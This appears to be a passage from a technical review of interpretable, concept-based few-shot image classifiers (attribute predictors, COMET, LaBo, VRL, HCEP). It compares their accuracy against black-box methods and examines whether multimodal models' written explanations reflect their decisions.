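Zarei and Komeili suggest that the low figure for present attributes on aPY comes from the large difference between its base and novel classes.

The overall accuracy on CUB makes the attribute predictor look more reliable than it is, because most attributes are absent from any given photograph. If a photograph shows 30 of the 312 attributes, the predictor detects about 24 of them, but it also marks about 66 of the 282 absent attributes as present. Only about a quarter of the attributes it reports would then be in the photograph according to the labels.

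Zarei and Komeili suggest that such values can still classify birds because high-level attributes generalise well to novel classes. Another likely reason is that the prototypes also consist of predicted values, so consistent mistakes cancel. If the network wrongly detects a striped breast in every photograph of a species, the error appears in both the prototype and the query and adds nothing to the distance between them. This doesn't affect the classification, but an explanation that mentions the striped breast is false. Errors reduce accuracy when they vary between photographs of the same species or make two species look alike.

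### Rules that are too simple

Even complete and correct concepts can fail if the rule that combines them is too limited. Debot and Marra illustrate this with exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear rule computes a score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers yes if the score is positive. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

| c₁ | c₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
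|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights works.

The prototype rule has the same limitation, because with squared Euclidean distance it is a linear classifier. For example, suppose males of one bird species have a black head and plain wings, while females have a pale head and striped wings. In a second species, adults have both the black head and the stripes, and young birds have neither. If the support set has equal numbers of each kind of bird, both species' prototypes are 0.5 on both attributes, so every query is equally far from them. A black-box prototypical network uses the same distance rule but could learn a coordinate that is high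 for one species and low for the other. An attribute classifier would need someone to add a suitable concept to its list.

Debot and Marra found this kind of failure in an experiment on adding two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits' identities, which are all the information the task requires. Using only these concepts, models that combined them with a neural network reached high accuracy, while models with linear rules were very inaccurate. A model with learned logic rules also did badly at first, although logic rules can express addition. It came close to perfect accuracy after Debot and Marra changed how it learned the rules, so its initial failure was a training problem.

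But putting a neural network on top of the concepts makes the decision rule unreadable. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish between having interpretable inputs to the decision and having an interpretable rule. A decision can have either without the other. In few-shot recognition, a flexible rule is also hard to learn from a support set of 5 to 25 images, which is a good reason to accept the limits of a simple rule.

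### A comparison with four black-box methods

However, when there are few examples, comparing images on a smaller set of selected attributes reduces noise. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes up for the losses.

Zarei and Komeili compared their attribute classifier, with its selector, against the prototypical network, MatchingNet, RelationNet and MAML, four black-box methods published between 2016 and 2018. MatchingNet compares a query with the support images by cosine similarity, and RelationNet trains a network to judge how similar two images are. MAML learns starting weights that a few training steps on the support set can adapt to new classes. All four methods used Conv-4, the small four-block network that the attribute predictor is also based on.

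| Dataset | Attribute classifier, 1-shot | Best black box, 1-shot | Gap, 1-shot | Gap, 3-shot | Gap, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 56.3% | 60.3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| aPY | 40.6% | 41.9% | 1.3 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| SUN | 61.4% | 63.7% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| AWA | 42.6% | 45.1% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The best black box was more accurate than the interpretable method in all twelve settings, by 3.2 percentage points on average. Zarei and Komeili describe their results as "on par" with the black boxes, though they say they don't expect an interpretable method to always be more accurate.

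Deciding by named attributes led to a small but fairly consistent loss of accuracy. Comparing the attribute classifier with the best of the four other methods, chosen after seeing the results, exaggerates the gap somewhat because the winner is partly a matter of luck. But the classifier also trailed in most comparisons with individual methods. Out of 48, it was behind in 31, ahead in 14 and tied in 3, and ten of its wins were against MAML. Averaged over the twelve settings, it reached 58.0%, compared with 60.9% for MatchingNet, 59.7% for the prototypical network, 58.8% for RelationNet and 54.1% for MAML.

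The prototypical network is the closest comparison, because it also assigns each query to the nearest prototype. On CUB, the attribute classifier was 2.5 points ahead of it at 1-shot, 0.4 behind at 3-shot and level at 5-shot, as would be expected if a smaller space helps most when data are scarcest. On the other three datasets, the attribute classifier was behind at every number of shots, by 1.3 to 2.3 points at 1-shot, so the advantage of a smaller space did not outweigh the losses there.

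Zarei and Komeili suggest that the gaps on CUB and AWA may arise because the attributes, or their quality, are inadequate. AWA labels attributes by class, so if the model predicted them perfectly, each query would match its class prototype exactly. The classifier would then make no mistakes, as long as the ten novel animals have different attribute lists. The gap on AWA must therefore come from errors in predicting the attributes, not from an incomplete list or a simple rule. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a photograph need not show every attribute of its class.

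The same reasoning doesn't work for CUB, because its attribute labels differ between photographs of the same species. Running the classifier on the true attribute labels of both support images and queries would show how much the attribute predictor lowers accuracy. Any remaining errors would come from missing information, inconsistent labels or the classification rule.

More attribute errors do not always mean a larger accuracy gap. On aPY, the predictor missed more than a third of the present attributes, yet the 1-shot gap was the smallest of the four. The same change of image collection also affected the black boxes, none of which exceeded 42%.

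### COMET, a concept-based classifier that beat the black boxes

The main evidence against a trade-off in few-shot recognition is COMET, a classifier by Cao and colleagues. Its concepts for birds are the 15 body parts whose positions people marked in CUB. The program draws a fixed-size box around each visible part and uses it as a mask mⱼ that keeps part j and hides the rest of the image.

Within each part's embedding fⱼ, the prototype pₖⱼ of class k is again the average of its support images. For a query x, the program adds up the distances over all parts:

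p(k | x) = exp(−Σⱼ d(fⱼ(x ∘ mⱼ), pₖⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(−Σⱼ d(fⱼ(x ∘ mⱼ), pₘⱼ)), with m running over all classes

The symbol ∘ means applying the mask. For bird images, Cao and colleagues save time by running the whole photograph through a single network once and applying the masks to the resulting feature map. So the embeddings for different parts share weights. The sum also includes a sixteenth "concept" that covers the entire image.

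The results for 5-way bird episodes on Conv-4 were:

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 57.1% | 76.1% |
| Ensemble of five prototypical networks | 64.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepEMD | 64.0% | 81.1% |
| COMET with automatically found regions | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| COMET with human-marked parts | 67.9% | 85.3% |

DeepEMD, a black-box method that finds the best match between local regions of two images, was the strongest single competitor. With human-marked parts, COMET beat it by 3.9 points at 1-shot and 4.2 at 5-shot. COMET also led on two tasks without images. Its 1-shot accuracy was 79.4% for recognising mouse cell types from gene activity, compared with 73.6% for the best competitor, and 71.5% for sorting news articles by topic, compared with 62.1%. Cao and colleagues conclude that COMET makes no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

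### Where COMET's advantage comes from

COMET received the part positions for the test photographs too, so it had the location of the beak before it compared anything. Its competitors lacked this information, so a black-box method had to find the useful regions itself.

Cao and colleagues tested how much the human marks matter by replacing them with 30 landmarks that a separate network finds without any part labels. The landmarks were noisy and sometimes fell on the background. COMET's 1-shot accuracy dropped from 67.9% to 64.8%, and its lead over DeepEMD shrank to 0.8 points, less than the uncertainty in either method's accuracy. At 5-shot it was slightly behind the ensemble. Even though the regions no longer had names, COMET kept 7.7 points of its 10.8-point improvement over a single prototypical network at 1-shot.

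This suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing several regions separately and combining the results, whether or not people have a word for each region. The experiments on data other than images also support this. Cao and colleagues replaced the human-defined concepts with random groups of input features, keeping the groups that scored best on validation data. The 1-shot accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 77.2% for cell types and from 71.5% to 70.1% for news articles, and was still higher than that of every black-box competitor.

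The ensemble was meant to rule out the possibility that any combination of several embeddings would do as well as COMET. On birds this test was incomplete, because memory limits kept the ensemble to five networks while COMET combined sixteen distances. On the other two tasks, the ensembles had as many members as COMET had concepts, and COMET was still far ahead, so the number of embeddings alone is unlikely to explain its success.

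The whole-image "concept" weakens COMET's claim to interpretability. It amounts to a prototypical network inside COMET, and its embedding is as hard to interpret as any other. Cao and colleagues found that images close together in this embedding often had similar backgrounds. COMET also uses the whole-image embedding in place of any part that isn't visible, so if four parts are out of view in every photograph of an episode, five of the sixteen distances come from the entire image.

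The part distances can be hard to interpret too. COMET scores a part's importance by how close the query is to a class's prototype for that part, so a wing that looks much the same in all five species gets a high score for each. Comparing distances between species would fix this, but it still wouldn't show what the network's similarity judgments are based on.

Rudin also points out that heatmaps leave the same question open. COMET is more informative than a heatmap in that its part distances determine the decision. But "beak" only names a place to look, not a property that a person can check, such as "curved beak". COMET shows that a few-shot classifier can base its decision on named parts and be more accurate than black boxes that lack part labels. It doesn't show whether a classifier that names what it found in those parts could do the same.

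### What a fair comparison has to equalise

Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and blame the difference on interpretability. Few-shot comparisons can be biased in less obvious ways, in favour of either the interpretable model or the black box.

The backbone, the network that turns pixels into features, affects accuracy more than most differences between methods do. When Cao and colleagues replaced Conv-4 with the slightly deeper Conv-6, accuracy on 1-shot bird episodes rose from 57.1% to 66.4% for the prototypical network and from 52.8% to 66.3% for MAML. Both gains are larger than any gap between the attribute classifier and the best black box. The seven black-box methods spanned 11 points on Conv-4 but only 2.4 on Conv-6. COMET reached 72.2% on Conv-6. Its lead over the prototypical network fell from 10.8 to 5.8 points,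 while its lead over the best black box grew from 3.9 to 5.4. Whether a deeper network appears to shrink or widen COMET's lead can therefore depend on the competing method.

Two models can use a backbone with the same name and still differ. Zarei and Komeili gave the last block of their attribute predictor one filter per attribute, so it has 312 filters for birds instead of the standard 64. A careful comparison would also match network size and tuning effort.

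Training labels are harder to match across methods. The attribute classifier learned from hundreds of attribute labels per bird photograph, while the four black boxes learned only from species labels. Zarei and Komeili mention two black-box methods that also train on attributes, AGAM and Dual TriNet, but left them out of the comparison. Tokmakov and colleagues had already found that attribute labels can make black-box features more accurate on novel classes. Deciding only by attributes may therefore reduce accuracy by more than the measured gap.

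Comparing three models with the same backbone would separate these effects. The first would train on species labels alone and classify images by unnamed features. The second would train on species and attribute labels but classify the same way. The third would train on the same labels as the second but classify only by its attribute predictions. The difference in accuracy between the first and second would show the value of the extra labels, and the difference between the second and third would show the accuracy lost by restricting the decision to named attributes. For COMET, the black box would also have to receive the part positions in every test image.

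Pretraining can affect accuracy more than all of this. The experiments above used small networks, and COMET's best 5-shot result on Conv-6 was 87.6%. With features from a strong pretrained network, Lafargue and colleagues measured about 97% on bird episodes of the same format. At that level, a classifier three points less accurate would make twice as many errors. Both classifiers in a comparison should start from the same pretrained weights, because a classifier whose pretraining included the novel species has an advantage unrelated to concepts. If a concept-based classifier uses a vision-language model to detect its concepts, the black box should also be given that model's image features.

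## Can language models supply concepts that close the gap?

A classifier that relies on hand-labelled attributes needs labelled base-class images, and its attribute list stays fixed even when new classes differ in ways the list doesn't cover. Since 2022, several research groups have replaced the labels with two pretrained models. A language model writes short phrases about the classes, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each phrase fits an image. Moving from birds to aircraft then requires new phrases but no attribute labels.

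Classifiers can be more accurate with generated phrases than with the human list of attributes. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained linear classifiers on the full CUB training set to tell all 200 species apart, using 312 concepts each time. The classifier was right 47.4% of the time with the crowd workers' own labels, so a network that predicted those labels perfectly would do no better with this kind of classifier. Accuracy was 52.6% with CLIP scores for the human-designed attributes and 65.2% with CLIP scores for phrases from GPT-3, an early large language model. The GPT-3 result benefits from a search that picked the 312 most useful phrases from a larger pool.

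### How LaBo writes, selects and weighs phrases

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, an early system of this kind. LaBo prompts GPT-3 to describe how each class looks, with separate prompts for colour, pattern and shape. GPT-3 returns 500 sentences per class, which cost about 20 cents at the time. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". LaBo also removes class names, because a phrase like "a cake made of carrot" would reveal the class carrot cake.

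GPT-3 receives only the class name and sometimes describes the wrong thing. For the ImageNet class "mouse", which is the animal, it described the computer device.

LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class, so the list for 200 bird species has 10,000. It builds each class's set one phrase at a time, always adding the phrase that most increases

F = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(c′, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c, and D(c) is high when a phrase fits the training images of only a few classes. The second sum runs over all candidate phrases c′ for the class and takes the similarity φ between each candidate and the closest chosen phrase, so a phrase that repeats an earlier one adds little. The constants α and β weight the two sums.

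To compute D(c), the program averages CLIP's score for the phrase over each class's training images and rescales the averages into shares q that add up to one. D(c) is the sum of q · log q over the classes. With three classes, a phrase with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets −0.64, and a phrase that fits all three equally gets −1.10, so the program ranks the first phrase higher. In a 1-shot task, each average comes from a single image.

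The score of class y for an image is

Σ ω(y, c) · (x · t(c)) = x · Σ ω(y, c) · t(c), summed over all phrases c

Here x and t(c) are CLIP's embeddings of the image and the phrase, and their product is the concept score. The weights ω are positive and add up to one for each class. Before training, LaBo sets them higher for phrases that GPT-3 generated about that class.

The right-hand side of the equation shows that LaBo compares the image with a weighted average of phrases, much as a prototypical network compares it with an average of support images. But because its average comes from text, LaBo has a rough classifier before training begins.

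### LaBo with one to sixteen images per class

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 datasets, including birds, food, aircraft, textures and skin lesions. The task is harder than a 5-way episode, because the classifier must choose among all of a dataset's classes at once (1,000 of them for ImageNet). The competitor was a linear classifier on image features from the same CLIP network. Mean accuracies were:

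| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 63.4% | 68.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 51.7% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 87.4% |

With one image, LaBo led the linear classifier by 11.7 points and was ahead on ten of the 11 datasets. The two were about level with four images, and LaBo was behind on all 11 datasets with 16. On birds, LaBo's accuracy with one image was 54.2%, compared with 47.7% for the linear classifier, but it trailed by 3 points with 16 images.

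The 1-shot lead was largest on classes that GPT-3 can describe well. On the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, LaBo scored 91.1% against 62.4%. The exception was a dataset of flowers, on which LaBo was 6 points behind. Many of its flower phrases describe nothing visible. For the Barberton daisy, the three phrases with the highest weights gave the dandelion's scientific name instead of the daisy's own, the city the flower is named after, and its membership of the daisy family.

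The comparison favours LaBo in one respect, because LaBo receives the class names, and through them what GPT-3 has learned about those classes, while the linear classifier has only the labelled images. CLIP can also score an image against a class name, so a black box could use the names too. CoOp, a black-box method, does this by learning a sequence of unnamed vectors to place around the name. With 16 images per class on five datasets, LaBo and CoOp both averaged 70.1%, and the linear classifier averaged 72.2%. These results don't show how much of LaBo's lead would remain against CoOp with only one image per class, which is a more important question.

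The lead also depends on having many phrases per class. With five per class instead of 50, 1-shot accuracy fell to 52.5%, about the same as the linear classifier's, and with one it was 41.9%. Even five per class adds up to 1,000 phrases for the bird dataset, though a reader interested in one species could start with the phrases weighted most heavily for it.

### Describing the labelled images instead of the class name

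A language model can't describe a class that is absent from its training data, and that data may include an obscure lichen's name but little about its appearance. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization*, derive the phrases from the few labelled images instead. Their method, VRL, uses LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model that accepts several images at once, and never needs the species' names.

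The program first prompts the model with pairs of images from different classes to name the feature that best distinguishes them. For two lichens, the output contrasted a flat, crust-like body with a branching one. The program also prompts the model with pairs from the same class to name a shared feature that sets the species apart. Five species with ten images each give 1,000 pairs across species and 225 within them, but 50 pairs of each kind were enough.

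The same model then rewrites the descriptions as questions. A difference becomes a question with two answers, one for each class of the pair, and a description of shared features becomes a list of statements to check. The model answers every question for every image, recording 0 or 1 for the two answers to a difference question, and 1 for yes or 0 for no for a statement. Each image becomes a list of zeros and ones, and an ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression, is trained on the lists from the labelled images. The model answers the same questions about each query image.

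The model answers every question for every image. If the question is whether a lichen is crust-like or branching, the model must pick one even for a third species that is neither. The answer can still help the classifier if it is the same for most images of that species, but it is then a poor description of what the image shows.

Yang, Yin and colleagues tested VRL on five families from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs by amateur naturalists. The families were lichens, wrasses, wild ryes, manzanitas and bulrushes, with five or six similar species each. Every method below had ten training images per species:

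| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LaBo, phrases from a language model with 70 billion parameters | 51.7% |
| VRL, LLaVA with 7 billion parameters | 58.5% |
| VRL, phrases from the 72-billion model, scored by CLIP | 60.6% |
| CLIP image features (black box) | 63.3% |
| DINO image features (black box) | 64.1% |
| VRL, LLaVA with 72 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| CLIP and DINO image features together (black box) | 72.9% |

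DINO is an image network that learns from pictures without labels or text.

The test set is small. With ten test images per species, the five families have about 260 in total, so the 95% interval around 67.9% extends nearly 6 points to either side:

1.96 · √(0.68 · 0.32 / 260) = 0.057

VRL's 4.7-point lead over CLIP features amounts to about 12 photographs, and it trails the two image networks together by about 13. Either difference could be due to chance. Its lead over LaBo, about 42 photographs, is much less likely to be.

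The accuracies are also the best from several classifiers, apparently chosen on the same test images. This made little difference for the large model, since logistic regression alone reached 67.4%. The choice of classifier matters more for the explanation. A decision tree, whose rule a person could follow question by question, reached only 41.7%. For the smaller model, two of the paper's tables report 58.5% and 62.1% for what appears to be the same setup, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

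The table also suggests where VRL's improvement over LaBo comes from. When CLIP scored VRL's phrases, accuracy was about 9 points above LaBo's, which suggests that phrases derived from images suit these species better than phrases derived from names. Using the large LLaVA model to answer the questions added another 7 points. VRL was slightly less accurate than CLIP's unnamed features when CLIP scored the phrases, and overtook them only with LLaVA, a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deciding through concepts.

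A fairer test would give the black box the same LLaVA model. Yang, Yin and colleagues ran this test by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on the labelled images with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. It reached 43.9% with ten images per species, well below VRL. With 200 images the gap was smaller, with LLaVA at 80.2% and VRL at 86.2%. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline on so little data, though, and a linear classifier on LLaVA's internal features might have done better.

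Larger tests support the method. In one with 1,000 species, the task was to pick the correct family out of 200. CLIP alone reached 73% and VRL 83%. Another used 3D shapes that image generators had produced from nonsense words such as "bouba" and "kepike", so no language model could have learned beforehand what they look like. With ten images per class and about 2,000 test images, VRL reached 83.0%. Attributes labelled by people gave 63.2%, and a competing method that prompts a language model for attributes and improves them by trial and error gave 63.3%. The small LLaVA model did slightly better than the large one on these shapes, perhaps because prior knowledge didn't help.

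### Concepts from a tree of categories

Two later systems do without generated phrases. The concepts in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* come from a tree of categories, which for ImageNet is WordNet, a database of word meanings. The system, HCEP, averages the CLIP embeddings of each class's labelled images, which is the prototype calculation again. It then averages the classes to get an embedding for each category above them. A concept is the difference between an embedding and the one above it:

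concept(polar bear) = a(polar bear) − a(bear)

In the paper's interpretation, this difference represents whatever distinguishes a polar bear from bears in general, such as white fur. Adding the differences from the top of the tree down to a class gives the class's own embedding, because the intermediate terms cancel. To classify an image, HCEP descends the tree one level at a time and looks for the path whose differences best reconstruct the image's embedding. It follows several candidate paths at once, so it can recover from an early mistake, such as choosing "object" instead of "animal". A linear classifier then predicts the class from the strength of each concept on the path.

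In few-shot tests on ImageNet, HCEP outperformed other interpretable methods, including an ordinary concept bottleneck and a search that ignored the tree. One likely reason is that a broad category draws on images from many classes, so the program can estimate "mammal" well even with only a dozen images of each animal.

The explanation "animal, mammal, cat" is less useful than "white eye, black forehead" because it ends with the class itself and includes no visible feature of the cat. "White fur" is a person's interpretation of a difference between two averages. If polar bears mostly appear on snow, that difference also includes the snow. HCEP also recovered the correct concepts more often than its competitors, but a concept counts as correct here if it is on WordNet's path to the true class, so this score largely follows from classifying the image correctly.

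### Concepts that people name afterwards

The mixture of LoRA experts by Ji and colleagues, which uses unnamed visual patterns as concepts, has some of the highest reported accuracies among few-shot classifiers with built-in explanations. On 5-way bird episodes, it reached 83.4% at 1-shot, 92.1% at 5-shot and 94.2% at 20-shot. The attribute classifier of Zarei and Komeili reached 56.3% at 1-shot, but it used a small network trained from scratch. Ji and colleagues started from DINO and trained on about 80% of CUB's photographs. The pretrained network probably accounts for most of the difference.

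The model has 312 patterns, as many as CUB has attributes, but they don't correspond to those attributes. For one support image, Ji and colleagues looked at where the five strongest patterns appeared and gave each a rough description. They called pattern 281 "red head", for example, and described another as the bird's white flank. These names come from a worked example with three photographs. Nobody tested whether pattern 281 also responds to red heads on other birds, or whether a second person would choose the same words.

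The decision doesn't rest on the patterns alone either. Before comparing images, the model adds a second list of 312 numbers to the pattern scores, computed from several layers of the image network:

F = h + E

The pattern scores are h, but E has no interpretation, so a person who sees a high value for "red head" can't tell how much of it came from the pattern. E is therefore a side channel that lets uninterpreted features bypass the concepts and affect the decision. When Ji and colleagues removed E, so that the model decided by its patterns alone, accuracy on birds fell from 83.4% to 79.8% with one image per class, but only from 92.1% to 91.7% with five.

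The 1-shot results may be fragile. On mini-ImageNet, a few-shot benchmark of 100 everyday classes, the model reached 81.3% accuracy with 312 patterns, but only 72.9% to 74.5% with 100, 400, 500 or 1,000. Accuracy varied similarly with the number of LoRA experts, the separate sets of added weights that the model chooses among. Three experts gave 81.3%, while one, six or eight gave about 73%. There is no obvious reason for accuracy to be about 7 to 8 points higher at one setting, and reporting that setting probably overstates the accuracy a user would get on a new dataset. At 5-shot, the differences were much smaller.

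### How far ahead are black boxes now?

Ji and colleagues compared their model only with other self-explaining models, so estimating its accuracy gap with a black box requires results from other sources. The table compares concept-based and black-box results on the same dataset with the same number of labelled images. Lafargue and colleagues measured the figure for pretrained bird features.

| Test | Concept-based | Black box |
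|---|---|---|
| 11 datasets, 1 image per class | LaBo, 63.4% | CLIP features, 51.7% |
| 11 datasets, 16 images per class | LaBo, 79.1% | CLIP features, 81.5% |
| iNaturalist families, 10 images per species | VRL, 67.9% | CLIP and DINO features, 72.9% |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | VRL, 94.3% | Tuned vision-language model, 98.2% |
| CUB, 5-way 5-shot | Mixture of LoRA experts, 92.1% | Pretrained features, 96.9% |

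The black boxes lead by 2 to 5 points in every row except the first, where the black box lacked the class names. This is close to the 3.2-point gap between hand-labelled attributes and the best black box on small networks. Accuracies are high in the last two rows, so the relative difference in errors is larger there. On mini-ImageNet, VRL makes about three times as many mistakes as the black box, and on birds the mixture of LoRA experts makes two and a half times as many.

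Neither comparison is well controlled. The bird results come from different pretrained networks and different splits of the species. The black box with 98.2% on mini-ImageNet is a large vision-language model that its developers tuned for few-shot tasks, while VRL had no training beyond the episode. With one image per class, there are no pairs within a class, so VRL could describe only differences between classes. Web images and text certainly include mini-ImageNet's everyday objects, so for models trained on them, the benchmark tests recall more than learning something new. Every black-box figure in the table is from 2024 or earlier, so the best current accuracy can only be equal or higher.

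### Does the meaning of the phrases produce the accuracy?

A phrase can improve a classifier without meaning anything relevant. Yan and colleagues showed this by replacing GPT-3's phrases about birds with strings of one to five random English words, such as "boy champagne" and "allied whose acrobat". CLIP scored every photograph against each string, and a linear classifier learned to recognise the 200 species from the scores. With 512 random strings, the classifier was as accurate as with 512 phrases about birds. Cutting the number to 256 made little difference, but with 64, the random strings did far worse than the real phrases.

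They suggest an explanation from geometry. CLIP represents each image as a list x of D numbers, and in their experiments D was 512. If T is the table whose rows are the embeddings of K phrases, the concept scores are

s = T · x

Suppose a black-box classifier scores a class by w · x. A concept-based classifier with weights v reproduces this score exactly if Tᵀ · v = w, because then v · s = v · T · x = w · x. Such weights exist for every w if the phrases' embeddings include D linearly independent vectors. Yan and colleagues expect the embeddings of random strings to be nearly orthogonal, so random strings probably meet this condition. The concept scores then contain the whole image embedding in different coordinates, and the words attached to those coordinates don't affect the accuracy.

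With 64 phrases, the scores keep only 64 of the 512 directions, so it matters which ones. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings", such as "orange wings". Small sets of these did better than random words because wing colours are relevant to birds, but large sets did worse because the phrases are so similar that information was lost.

A long list of sensible phrases is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the phrases' meanings, and a short list is stronger evidence. With 32 phrases chosen by Yan and colleagues' search, the classifier identified 60.3% of the birds, close to the 64.1% it identified with 400. With 32 human-designed attributes scored by CLIP, it identified 28.7%. However, the search needs a full training set. It first learns 32 free vectors that separate the species well, then replaces each with the nearest available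 phrase, so a phrase may only approximate the vector it replaces.

LaBo's list for birds has 10,000 phrases, many more than the 768 dimensions of the larger CLIP network it uses. But the random-word argument doesn't fully apply. LaBo's weights must be positive and add up to one, so they can't reproduce an arbitrary black-box classifier. More importantly, random words can at best preserve what the image features already contain, so they can't explain LaBo's 11.7-point lead over those features with one image per class.

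Another of LaBo's experiments suggests that the content of the phrases does matter when images are scarce. On ImageNet, 1-shot accuracy was 51.1% with phrases from the largest version of GPT-3 and 43.1% with phrases from the smallest, compared with 42.3% for the linear classifier. With the full training set, which averages over a thousand images per class, accuracy was 84.0% with phrases from either version.

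A phrase can be useful without describing a visible property, though. One of LaBo's top three phrases for the water buffalo is "heaviest living species of bovid". Nobody can check this in a photograph, but CLIP may place it close to "water buffalo" because both appear in similar texts, in which case the phrase stands in for the class name. The problem seems worse with phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues found that these phrases overlapped more with the class names in embedding space than GPT-3's phrases did.

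Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues also asked people to check LaBo's concept scores. For each of the highest-weighted phrases, annotators saw the ten images that CLIP had ranked as the best match and marked those to which the phrase applied. On average over the 11 datasets, they marked 14.1% of the images, compared with 22.5% when LaBo chose its phrases at random from GPT-3's output. So the selection step, which raised 1-shot accuracy by about 4 points, also produced phrases that CLIP matched to images less accurately. The researchers suggest that selection favours more specific phrases, which CLIP recognises less reliably. The percentages are also low partly because the CIFAR images are tiny and annotators didn't know some of the vocabulary. Even so, a high score for a LaBo phrase is poor evidence that the image shows what the phrase describes.

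VRL's phrases did much better in a different check, in which people judged 93 of 100 sampled phrases to be true of the image and relevant to the species. Families with more such phrases tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.84, but over only five families). This check covers only the descriptions, but the classifier uses the model's answers about new photographs. LLaVA could describe a seed head correctly in one image and still answer wrongly when asked about the seed head in another.

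The random-word problem can also affect yes-or-no answers, because answers to irrelevant questions can separate species if they are consistent within each one. One test would be to ask the wrasse questions about the wild ryes and train the classifier on the answers. If accuracy stayed near the 74% that VRL achieved on wild ryes, the meaning of the questions would contribute little to that result.

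## Can a multimodal model explain its own few-shot decisions?

VRL uses a multimodal language model only to answer questions about images, and a separate classifier makes the decision. A multimodal language model can also do the whole task itself, which is called in-context classification. The user prompts it with the labelled support images, then the query image and the names of the possible classes, and the model outputs one of the names. The model's weights stay fixed, so adding a class only makes the prompt longer. The user can also ask for reasons in the same prompt.

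A multimodal model might output "Siamese, because the cat has blue eyes and a dark face". A concept bottleneck can give a similar explanation, but there, changing the value for "blue eyes" can change the class scores. A multimodal model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes each from everything that precedes it, so reasons written after the class name can't have influenced it. If the reasons come first, they may have influenced the name, but the model still has direct access to the images and could have produced the same name whatever the reasons were.

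*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which language models ignored their own written reasoning or gave plausible but misleading reasons. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) states that developers design vision-language models for general visual understanding, not for explaining a classifier's decisions. A feature such as a cat's blue eyes may be present in an image without being the reason for the label.

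### Five ways to ask for an answer

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tested whether asking for an explanation changes a model's accuracy. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models with public weights (Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 8B and Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout). The images came from CIFAR-10 and from datasets of 102 flower species, 37 pet breeds and 47 textures. Each episode had two, three or four classes, with one or five labelled images per class, and every model received the same episodes in all five conditions.

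In the baseline condition, the model output only a class name. In the other four, it first had to write an explanation:

- a short justification in plain language
- a list of the fewest visible features that support the decision
- a list of features, if-then rules for all the classes, and the rule that fits the query
- axioms in description logic, a formal language in which software can check whether a conclusion follows

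For a dandelion, the axioms might define the class as anything with yellow petals and toothed leaves. The model would then record that the query image has both and name the rule that applies. All the prompts instructed the model to rely on visible evidence rather than outside knowledge.

| Written before the class name | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
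| Nothing | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Plain language | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Feature list | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Logic axioms | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

Average accuracy fell with each step towards more formal explanations. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than only deciding. However, none of the four models lost accuracy at every step, and two were most accurate when they explained their decisions in plain language.

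### Does explaining cause the drop?

The experiment consisted of 2,080 runs, with 416 episodes per condition. Each episode had one query per class, for a total of 1,152 queries per condition. The models classified 1,080 of these correctly without an explanation and 1,038 with logic axioms, a difference of 42 images.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues name McNemar's test, which suits this design, but report no result for the drop in accuracy. The significance tests they do report concern other questions, such as the effect of more support images. McNemar's test counts only the queries on which the two conditions differ:

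z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of queries answered correctly without an explanation but incorrectly with axioms, and c is the number for which the reverse was true. There were 72 errors without an explanation and 114 with axioms, so b − c is 42, b + c is at most 186, and z is at least 3.1. If all the answers were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 500 experiments. The evidence is weaker than that because four models answered the same queries, and queries in the same episode shared their support images.

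A bigger problem is that 35 of the 42 additional errors with axioms come from Qwen3 VL 8B. The other three models together got 806 of 864 queries right without an explanation and 799 with axioms. This drop of 0.8 points is weak evidence about multimodal models in general.

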